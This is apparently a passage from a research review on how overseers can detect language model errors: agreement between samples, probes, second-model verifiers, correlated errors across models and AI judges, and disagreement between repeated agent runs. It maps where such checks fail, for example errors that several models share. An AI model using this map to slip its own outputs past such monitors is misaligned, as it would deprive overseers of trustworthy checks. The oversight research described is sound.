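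Token probabilities can sometimes help distinguish wrong unanimous answers from right ones. On six of the seven datasets in *From Tokens to Semantics*, the model's typical uncertainty about individual tokens was higher for the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues used the raw scores that the software converts into probabilities. The conversion keeps only the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 get the same probabilities as two with 12 and 11. They suspected that low scores overall are a sign of too little relevant training, so they averaged the raw scores of the tokens in the answers. Among unanimous answers, where semantic entropy always has an AUROC of 0.5, this average had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better than chance but still gives an overseer a poor ranking.

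### Common misconceptions

TruthfulQA's 817 questions are designed around misconceptions, so a model that has learned what people usually write will often have learned the wrong answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on this set for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. Asking the models whether an answer was true did no better on average, with scores from 0.44 to 0.64.

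Probes trained on labelled answers scored between 0.80 and 0.94 for the same four models. This suggests that the models represent something about which answers are correct, even when their outputs don't show it. The probes' advantage was specific to misconceptions. On three sets of more ordinary questions, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as reading its hidden states.

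The probe scores may not carry over to answers that a model writes itself, because Cho and colleagues fed the models ready-made right and wrong answers and read the hidden states at the end. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA was also close to guessing on other question sets, with average AUROCs from 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several sets at once raised the averages to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models taught to follow instructions. To use a probe, an overseer would need labelled examples from a range of subjects, which semantic entropy doesn't require.

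### Agreement on harder problems

Self-consistency is also less reliable on hard problems than its results on school maths suggest. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, 50 per question, that 53 participants in a graduate computing course had drawn from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The questions came from a mathematics competition and from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

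Higher agreement went with more correct answers in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The weakest correlation was for the full GPT-4.1, the study's most consistent model, on the science questions. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

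The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison using known model versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1 was again more consistent than the smaller model, and each was right 48% of the time.

Ding also found that some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions came from the position of the options. If a model leans towards option C, its samples will agree regardless of the science. An overseer can expose this by shuffling the options between samples, because the model's answers will then stop matching.

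Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples per question from two small models on the same science questions. Majority voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Voting does harm wherever a wrong answer is the most common one, but large gains on fewer questions can make up for many such losses.

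Even at the highest level of agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, little better than picking one of four options at random, but that figure is rough because few questions reached that level for Llama.

The probability of the answer itself did not help much either. Bahuguna compared the probability Qwen gave to the option it chose with that of the next-best option. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the chosen option typically led by at least 20.4 nats, or odds of hundreds of millions to one. The model writes the answer letter after its reasoning has reached a conclusion, so the letter's probability mostly reflects that conclusion and is a poor guide to whether another attempt would reach the same one.

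### Reasoning with the same weights

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them more accurate, but it could also lead more of their samples to the same mistake. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one can't show whether this happens, because the two usually also differ in size, data and training.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing the weights. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6. The study also included four other models from two families, for a total of 74,944 samples, but only the two Qwen3 models were compared with reasoning on and off.

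For each problem, Althoubi calculated a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the samples are the same. If n samples are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index is:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The sum runs over each distinct wrong answer. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, with three answering 12 and two answering 15. Then C = (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. C would be 1 if all five had answered 12 and 0 if all five had differed. The index leaves out correct answers, so a model can become more accurate without changing C.

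Averaged over problems with at least two wrong samples, the index rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on:

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
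| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The evidence is mainly that all ten comparisons showed a rise. If the switch had no effect and the comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, since they involve only two models, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero.

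There is also a selection problem, because the models made fewer mistakes with reasoning on, so the average covered fewer and probably harder problems. On MATH-500, the smaller model had 25 problems with at least two errors when it reasoned and 117 when it didn't. Althoubi repeated the analysis on only the problems where both modes made at least two errors. One comparison had too few problems left. In the other nine, the average still rose, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 in the original analysis.

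A preference for certain option positions can't easily explain the multiple-choice results, because the weights and prompts were the same with and without reasoning. On the open-ended mathematics, reasoning also cut the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number without it. That count is weaker evidence than the index, since a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers anyway.

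### Why voting loses so little

Majority voting removed at least as large a share of errors for reasoning models as for non-reasoning ones, although it should work less well if errors cluster more. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed 25% of errors both for the four reasoning models and for the four non-reasoning ones, counting each Qwen3 mode as a separate model. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points on average for the reasoning models, compared with 3.5 for the others, but the reasoning models were already about 95% accurate and had little left to gain. On the other benchmarks, voting removed 16% of errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the non-reasoning ones.

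The way errors cluster matters mainly on problems where fewer than half the samples are right, because otherwise the right answer wins the vote anyway. Althoubi explains the result with two opposing effects on these problems. First, reasoning makes them less common, reducing their average share from 36.9% to 13.6% in the Qwen3 comparisons. Second, clustered errors should make it harder for a minority of right answers to win. Where at least one sample was right, voting picked the right answer on 9.8% of these problems for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. That difference could easily be chance, so the evidence is stronger for the first effect.

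An overseer needs agreement to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it did this a little less well with reasoning on. On MATH-500, turning reasoning on lowered the AUROC of agreement from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger. Over the other four benchmarks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 and from 0.893 to 0.830, respectively. Agreement was still a good guide to correctness on these benchmarks, particularly in mathematics.

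The scores were lower on multiple choice, partly because of lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. No signal from its outputs can separate the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. If its overall accuracy is a, then K = (a − c)/(1 − c), and the highest possible AUROC is:

K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a

Google's Gemma 3 12B was right 38.6% of the time on GPQA Diamond, where c is 0.25. The formula gives K = 0.18, so more than half of the model's right answers would be lucky guesses, and the ceiling is 0.735. Its score of 0.605 is still poor, but less poor than it looks when compared with a maximum of 1.

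Althoubi also tried giving confident samples more weight in the vote, but none of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark significantly beat a plain majority. In a formula that combined six signals, a higher token probability counted in an answer's favour when the smaller Qwen3 model didn't reason, but against it when the model did. An overseer who combines token probabilities with agreement therefore has to recalibrate them for each model and mode.

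### Why models repeat the same mistake

Researchers have proposed several causes for repeated errors, but the evidence doesn't yet show which are right. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data, or biases that models pick up when they learn from example answers. The TruthfulQA results fit the first idea. Semantic entropy performed near chance on that benchmark even for GPT-2, an old model trained only to predict text, so later training can't be the whole explanation.

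The second proposed cause is post-training, in which developers adapt a text predictor to follow instructions and match people's preferences. This can concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Ding suggests this as a possible reason for GPT-4.1's high agreement but does not test it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-following models are overconfident where base models are not, which gives the explanation some support.

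Reinforcement learning on checkable answers may narrow outputs further. A model attempts problems in mathematics or programming and receives a reward when its final answer passes a check. This makes the rewarded lines of reasoning more likely, and nothing rewards the model for keeping alternatives open. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that such training reduced the variety of directions a model would consider at branching points in its reasoning. The steps became less varied in meaning rather than in style. The study examined only correct solutions, so it doesn't show that wrong answers converge.

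Althoubi's own experiment covers wrong answers, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode also brings in whatever behavior its developers trained into that mode. Reasoning at length, the training, or both might concentrate the errors.

Althoubi also proposes that concentrated errors explain Bahuguna's results, which Bahuguna left unexplained. This can be only a partial explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models has a reasoning mode, so something else must have made their wrong answers agree. A more direct test would measure one model's collision index on the same problems after each stage of its training.

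## Does asking different models catch errors that one model repeats?

Asking a second model catches many of the errors that one model repeats, because separately trained models often repeat different errors. It misses errors that both models make, and accurate models tend to have a larger share of their errors in common than weak models do.

### Agreement with itself and with others

Hamidieh and colleagues designed their measure of epistemic uncertainty, introduced earlier, for answers that a model repeats. In symbols, with r and r′ as two answers from the model under test, q as an answer from another model and s as their similarity in meaning, it is:

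epistemic uncertainty = average s(r, r′) − average s(r, q)

The formula measures how much more closely the model's answers agree with each other than with other models' answers. If the model's own answers vary widely, their average agreement is low, which limits how large the difference can be.

The experiment tested five models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on ten tasks, including trivia, school maths, translation and summarising. Both methods used ten answers per question. One drew all ten from a single model to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and the other drew two from each of the five models to measure total uncertainty, the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

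In the third of cases where a model's samples agreed most, wrong answers had higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. The difference shrank as agreement fell, and it was still present in the 5% of cases with the most agreement. Some earlier systems saved money by querying a second model only when the first model's samples disagreed. That rule skips the cases where Hamidieh and colleagues found a second model most useful.

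Across all models and tasks, total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.707 for aleatoric uncertainty alone. The gain was large on questions that require combining facts from several documents (0.58 to 0.73) and small on TruthfulQA's common misconceptions (0.53 to 0.56). Epistemic uncertainty alone was often close to chance, such as 0.53 on real Google searches, so an overseer should add it to self-consistency rather than use it alone. On short factual questions, the AUROC also rose for two larger commercial models, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

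Taking more samples from the same model helped less than asking different models. In one trivia test, 20 answers from Google's Gemma 2 gave an AUROC of 0.71, while one answer from each of the five models gave 0.84. The main results on the same question set show a smaller advantage, from 0.77 to 0.82 on average, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The measure worked best when a question had a single correct answer that models phrase in similar ways. On summaries, models gave different but equally good answers, which raised the score even when no answer was wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA result to the same problem. Misconceptions shared by all five models would also explain that result.

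### Letting a second model read the answer

Tan and colleagues report the most encouraging figure on repeated errors. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, and Llama consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. On the rest, Llama may have answered correctly, varied its answers, or consistently given a different wrong answer.

Their cross-model probe makes use of this difference:

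1. Give the first model's question and answer to a second model, the verifier, and save the verifier's hidden states.
2. Train one probe on the first model's hidden states and another on the verifier's, using answers already marked right or wrong.
3. Combine the two error scores as (1 − λ) × own score + λ × verifier's score, and choose the λ between 0 and 1 that works best on a separate set of marked answers.

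Adding the verifier improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.10 in AUROC. Half of these comparisons tested the probes on a question set they were not trained on. For Qwen2.5-7B's errors on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter verifier raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 if it came from the same family and to 0.845 if it was a Llama model. Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, so the first model's own hidden states added nothing useful.

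Probes require labelled answers and access to a model's internals. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, avoid the labels. They run the verifier once over the finished answer and record the probability it assigns to each token. Cross-model perplexity is:

exp[−(1/T) Σ log p(tokenₜ)]

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and p is the verifier's probability for each token given the question and the preceding tokens. If the answer is the single token "1942", the perplexity is 50 when the verifier assigns it a probability of 0.02 and 1.25 when the probability is 0.8. Cross-model entropy uses the same pass but averages the verifier's entropy at each position, so it measures how spread out the verifier's probabilities are over possible next tokens, regardless of which token the first model chose.

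Gorbett and Jana compared these measures with several alternatives. The AUROCs below are averages over pairs in which the verifier's accuracy exceeded the first model's by more than five percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Signal | MMLU | Trivia with a source passage | Trivia without one | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
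| Asking the verifier whether the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Having the verifier answer too, and comparing the answers | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The simplest method, comparing two answers, matched or beat both single-pass measures on every set and was far better on maths. The single-pass measures appeal mainly because reading an answer takes less compute than writing one. Asking the verifier to judge the first model's answer was hardly better than guessing on three of the four sets, so an overseer with enough compute for a second answer should collect it independently.

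A verifier about as accurate as the model it checks can be worse at detecting errors than that model's own uncertainty. When Qwen 7B checked Mistral 7B's trivia answers, the two models' accuracy differed by one percentage point, and cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own token entropy. Gorbett and Jana did not test any verifier that was less accurate than the model it checked. Across their trivia pairs, a larger accuracy gap went with better detection, but on MMLU the gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of equal size and different families.

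### Looking at what the models disagree about

A vote count treats every three-to-two split alike, whether the minority has found a fact that the majority overlooked or has made a weak argument. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) tried to tell these cases apart. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different role such as devil's advocate, answered 2,750 questions. For each split vote, the same model rated how much evidence the two sides shared, how strong the minority's argument was, how confident the majority sounded, and whether their reasoning diverged early or only at the conclusion. A logistic regression then combined these and other ratings with the vote.

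The method averaged an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for vote counting alone. On MMLU, it could answer 66% of questions while staying 95% accurate, whereas vote counting could answer 40%. The regression needs examples with known answers, but it did equally well on average when those examples came from other question sets.

The ratings help with split votes but barely help with repeated errors. When all five copies agree, there is no disagreement to rate, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the AUROC among unanimous answers was only 0.59. Changing the members of the group helped more with misconceptions. After Jiang replaced two of the five copies with Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC of a plain vote count on TruthfulQA rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The mixed group split on fewer questions than the original group (49% instead of 54%), but its splits predicted errors better.

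### Models share mistakes

One argument against relying on a second model is that two models often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

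Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong options are more plausible than others. It is still just as much of a problem for an overseer, who sees two models agree and can't tell that both chose the same wrong option.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts 74% agreement for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a developer added only two points. On the other leaderboard, sharing a developer or an architecture added seven or eight points each. Models listed under different developers can also share errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

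Raw agreement is a poor way to compare pairs of models with different accuracy, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

1. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each draws from its own probabilities. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for every option and add up the products, then average over questions.
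2. Expected agreement assumes that the models are independent. It equals p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(k − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option and k is the number of options.
3. The similarity score is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Suppose two models always put all their probability on one of four options, and each is right 80% of the time. Their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653. If both are right on 75% of questions and give the same wrong answer on another 10%, their observed agreement is 0.85, and the score is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.57. Independent models would score 0, and identical models that are this certain would score 1.

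Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Harder questions explained little of the trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. The researchers did not establish its cause.

Shared mistakes also distort the scores given by AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 67%. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that, even after adjusting for accuracy, all of them gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

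### Correlated forecasts

Models' errors appear to be even more correlated in forecasting, although the headline figure overstates the correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

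Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Both models' errors therefore include the same outcome, which makes them correlate even when the forecasts are unrelated. If two programs drew unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, for events that happen half the time, the outcomes would have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts 0.04, so the errors would correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. The 0.77 correlation is therefore weak evidence that the models share misconceptions.

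All three models erred in the same direction, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points. An overseer watching only for disagreement would miss this shared bias.

### Newer models

The 2025 studies used older models, but measurements from 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs where the preferred response was known. The judges averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56. A standard formula, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], converts the number of judges n and the mean correlation ρ to an effective number of independent judges. For these three judges, it gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4.

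Using frontier models from different companies did little to make their errors more independent. The correlation between errors was 0.42 on average for frontier models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. The errors of small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models.

A low correlation doesn't by itself make a useful second judge, however, since a coin has a correlation of zero with everything. If two judges have error rates a and b, they are both wrong on a share ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)] of the pairs. Each choice has only two options, so these are the errors on which they agree. Using Hossain and colleagues' averages, with error rates of 8% for the frontier judges and 34% for the open-weight ones, gives a rough idea of what each kind of second judge adds to a frontier judge:

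| Second judge | First judge's errors it exposes | Pairs on which the two disagree | Disagreements where the first judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another company | 40% | 6% | 50% |
| Small open-weight model | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 8% |

The open-weight judge exposes more of the frontier judge's errors than a second frontier judge does, but mostly because it disagrees with so many judgments. A person would have to review about eight of its disagreements to find one error. With a second frontier judge, a person would have to review two, but 60% of the first judge's errors would never come up for review.

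The true share of missed errors may be somewhat lower. If some reference labels are wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with them, which looks like a shared mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among open-weight judges. But those judges were already wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would affect them less than they would affect judges that are wrong on 8%.

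### How many repeated errors a second model exposes

These studies' estimates differ widely. Tan and colleagues' figure suggests that a second model might avoid up to 90% of the first model's self-consistent errors, while the frontier judges would expose only 40% of each other's errors.

The format of the answers probably accounts for much of the difference. Tan and colleagues' models wrote short free-text answers, which can be wrong in many different ways. When judges choose between two responses, any two judges who are wrong must have picked the same one. Tan and colleagues also counted an error as shared only if the second model repeated it on every sample. The frontier judges gave one verdict each, so their figure covers all errors, not just repeated ones. None of these studies measured how many of a 2026 frontier model's self-consistent errors another frontier model exposes.

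Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models get wrong, so it is not the share of one model's errors that a second model would miss. If the second model were right on half of the first model's errors and repeated the same wrong answer on 60% of the rest, it would miss 30% of the first model's errors.

In the earlier example of a model with 800 known answers and 50 misconceptions, more samples could not raise accuracy among the accepted answers above 94.1%. Suppose a second model agrees with all 800 correct answers. Accuracy rises to 99.4% if the second model exposes 90% of the misconceptions, and to 96.4% if it exposes 40%. A real second model would also reject some of the correct answers.

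### Choosing the other models

A good second model is about as accurate as the first or better, and makes different mistakes. Brand names are a weak guide to whether models make different mistakes, so an overseer has to look at their outputs. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare them. Two texts have many patterns in common if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing the longer one alone. They also corrected for similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

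They then checked how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, adjusting for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. This score fell from 0.167 for pairs with the most similar text to 0.086 for pairs with the most different text. Pairs whose responses differed most in meaning scored no lower than those whose responses differed least. The association between the compression-based measure of text difference and shared errors was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning) but had the same sign on all ten benchmarks. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

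If an overseer has questions with known answers, it is better to count shared failures directly. For a group of three or more models, Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that comparing them two at a time is not enough. Imagine three models and four questions, with each model wrong on two:

| Question | Models that are wrong in group A | Models that are wrong in group B |
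|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and second | All three |
| 2 | First and third | First |
| 3 | Second and third | Second |
| 4 | None | Third |

In both groups, every pair of models is wrong together on exactly one question, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But group B has one question that every model gets wrong, and group A has none.

Chen found that real models resemble group B more than their pairwise correlations imply. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on those correlations. On graduate-level science questions, there was no multiple-choice question that all of the models got wrong. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, all of them got 10 of 79 questions wrong. At least one model in a large group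 will nearly always pick the right option, if only by luck, so multiple-choice tests can make a group look safer than it is. These counts are small, and they include questions on which the models gave different wrong answers, so an overseer could still catch those errors from the disagreement.

Asking different models is still much better than sampling one model repeatedly. In one of Chen's comparisons, errors correlated at 0.80 between samples of the best model and at 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. In Hamidieh and colleagues' tests, adding a third model usually brought the largest improvement.

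Letting the extra models vote can reduce accuracy. Chen tested all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models and found that a majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Sending disagreements to a person avoids this loss, since the weaker models' answers then prompt a review instead of replacing the best model's answer.

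## Does disagreement between repeated runs reveal an agent's mistakes?

Disagreement between repeated runs reveals many of an agent's mistakes when the task is to look up an answer in a few steps. This is partly because runs disagree and fail more often on hard questions. There is much less evidence about long tasks, and an overseer can't simply repeat a run that sends emails or deletes files.

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as searching, editing files or running commands. A run is one complete attempt at a task. The agent receives the result of each action before choosing the next, so a small random difference early in a run can change everything that follows.

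### What can differ between runs

Imagine asking an agent ten times which of two film directors was born first. In seven runs it looks up the first director and then the second, and in three it does the reverse. An overseer can compare the runs in several ways:

- Self-consistency and entropy apply to the final answers, just as they do to ordinary samples.
- The number of distinct action sequences measures how much the agent's method varies. Here there are two.
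- The point where runs part is the first step at which their actions differ. A finer score is the share of pairs of runs whose actions match up to a given step. Here 24 of the 45 pairs match at the first step, or 53%.
- The spread in run length is the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

Both orders of looking up the directors work equally well, so different actions don't necessarily mean that a run has gone wrong.

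### 8,000 runs on 200 questions

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, tested how well differences between repeated runs predict mistakes, using 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed in with eight irrelevant ones. The agents could search for a document, retrieve it or finish with an answer. Four models attempted each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs of about five steps each.

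Agents were right much more often on questions where their ten runs followed one or two action sequences than where they followed four or more:

| Model | Accuracy with 1–2 sequences | Accuracy with 4 or more | AUROC for detecting wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

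The AUROCs are probably slightly too high, because they come from whichever measure of consistency worked best for each model on these same questions. Consistency still did better than asking the models how confident they were. On 100 of the questions, Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The ratings had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for consistency, and combining the two brought no improvement.

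Much of the gap comes from question difficulty. Mehta rated each question by how often all four models got it right. On the 132 easiest questions, the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent cases shrank to 17 percentage points for Gemini, 11 for Llama and 7 for GPT-5. It disappeared for Claude, which was right over 90% of the time in both cases. After adjustment for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

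On the 36 hardest questions, consistent cases did worse for three of the models, partly because the automatic marker rejected correct answers such as "Pasek and Paul" when the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul". With a marker based on shared words, consistent cases did 9 to 16 points better for all four models. But about 70% of the consistent answers marked wrong on these questions really were wrong.

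A signal that mostly tracks difficulty can still help an overseer who doesn't know which questions are hard. It adds less for someone who already has a good idea of the difficulty, and it may add nothing for Claude.

The overseer also has to wait for the runs to finish, because agreement at the second step predicted whether the majority answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60 across the four models. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, and its accuracy was 72% on those and 86% on the others. Claude's and GPT-5's runs diverged that early on only 4–6% of questions.

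Other studies found a similar pattern. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, collected 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data. Agents were correct 90% of the time when their runs used similar sequences of tools and 61% when they did not. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) shows how often consistent answers are wrong. On 62 of its 94 questions, the agent was right in at least 80% of runs. On another 21, it was right in at most 20% of runs but gave the same answer in at least 60% of them. The agent therefore answered fairly consistently on at least 21 of the 32 questions where it was right in fewer than 80% of runs.

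### Abstaining works better than voting

An overseer with three runs can return the majority answer, or accept an answer only when all three agree and send the rest to a person. Mehta found that the second approach worked much better for three of the four models. The last column below follows from Mehta's figures:

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage | Share of a single run's errors sent to a person |
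|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | 38% |

Claude's three runs agreed on 61.8% of questions and were wrong on 12.2% of those, or 7.5% of all questions. A single run was wrong on 18.5% of all questions, so the remaining 11 percentage points, or 59% of its errors, were on questions where the runs disagreed. The person would have to review those questions, 38% of the total, to find these errors.

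Voting gains 2 points at most because it helps only when the runs disagree and the right answer is the most common. Abstaining gains 6 to 14 points for Llama, GPT-5 and Claude because it only requires the runs to disagree. Mehta says that an early wrong action, such as searching for the wrong person, can commit a run to a wrong answer, and voting fails if most runs take that action. Mehta contrasts the small gains from voting with the 5 to 17 points that Wang and colleagues reported for ordinary samples. The comparison is a little unfair because Wang and colleagues' headline result used 40 samples. With ten runs, voting gained 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude.

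Consistent errors limit both approaches. Claude's majority answer was wrong on 33 questions, and on 20 of them (61%) its ten runs followed only one or two action sequences. For Llama, the share was 25%. Claude behaved this consistently on 155 of the 200 questions, so a low error rate on those produced more mistakes than a higher error rate on the other 45. Some of the 20 may have been marked wrong by mistake. The result still fits Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones.

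Agreement among Gemini's final answers was little better than chance at identifying errors. Using it to choose 35% of questions to send to a person caught 38% of the errors. Yet Gemini's action sequences predicted errors better than any other model's did. Mehta attributes the poor result to consistent wrong answers, but these made up 9% of Gemini's questions, the same as for GPT-5, so the result remains puzzling. An overseer should therefore test both measures on tasks with known answers before relying on either.

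### Do agents fail differently on longer tasks?

Looking up facts in a fixed set of documents is very different from working for hours on a company's systems. Mehta also ran the four models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real bugs in software. Runs averaged between 10 and 82 steps, depending on the model. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as before, but Mehta had success rates for only ten of the tasks, so the test doesn't show whether disagreement predicts failure on SWE-bench.

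Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer indirect evidence. They split models' errors into squared bias and variance, as described earlier, and call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". For coding agents, they recorded which of a task's automatic tests each run passed.

Suppose two agents attempt ten tasks with one test each, and both fail 10% of their runs. The first always passes nine tasks and always fails the tenth, so all its error is bias and its score is 0. The second passes every task 90% of the time. On each task, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its score is 0.9. Repeating the runs would often expose the second agent's failures but never the first's.

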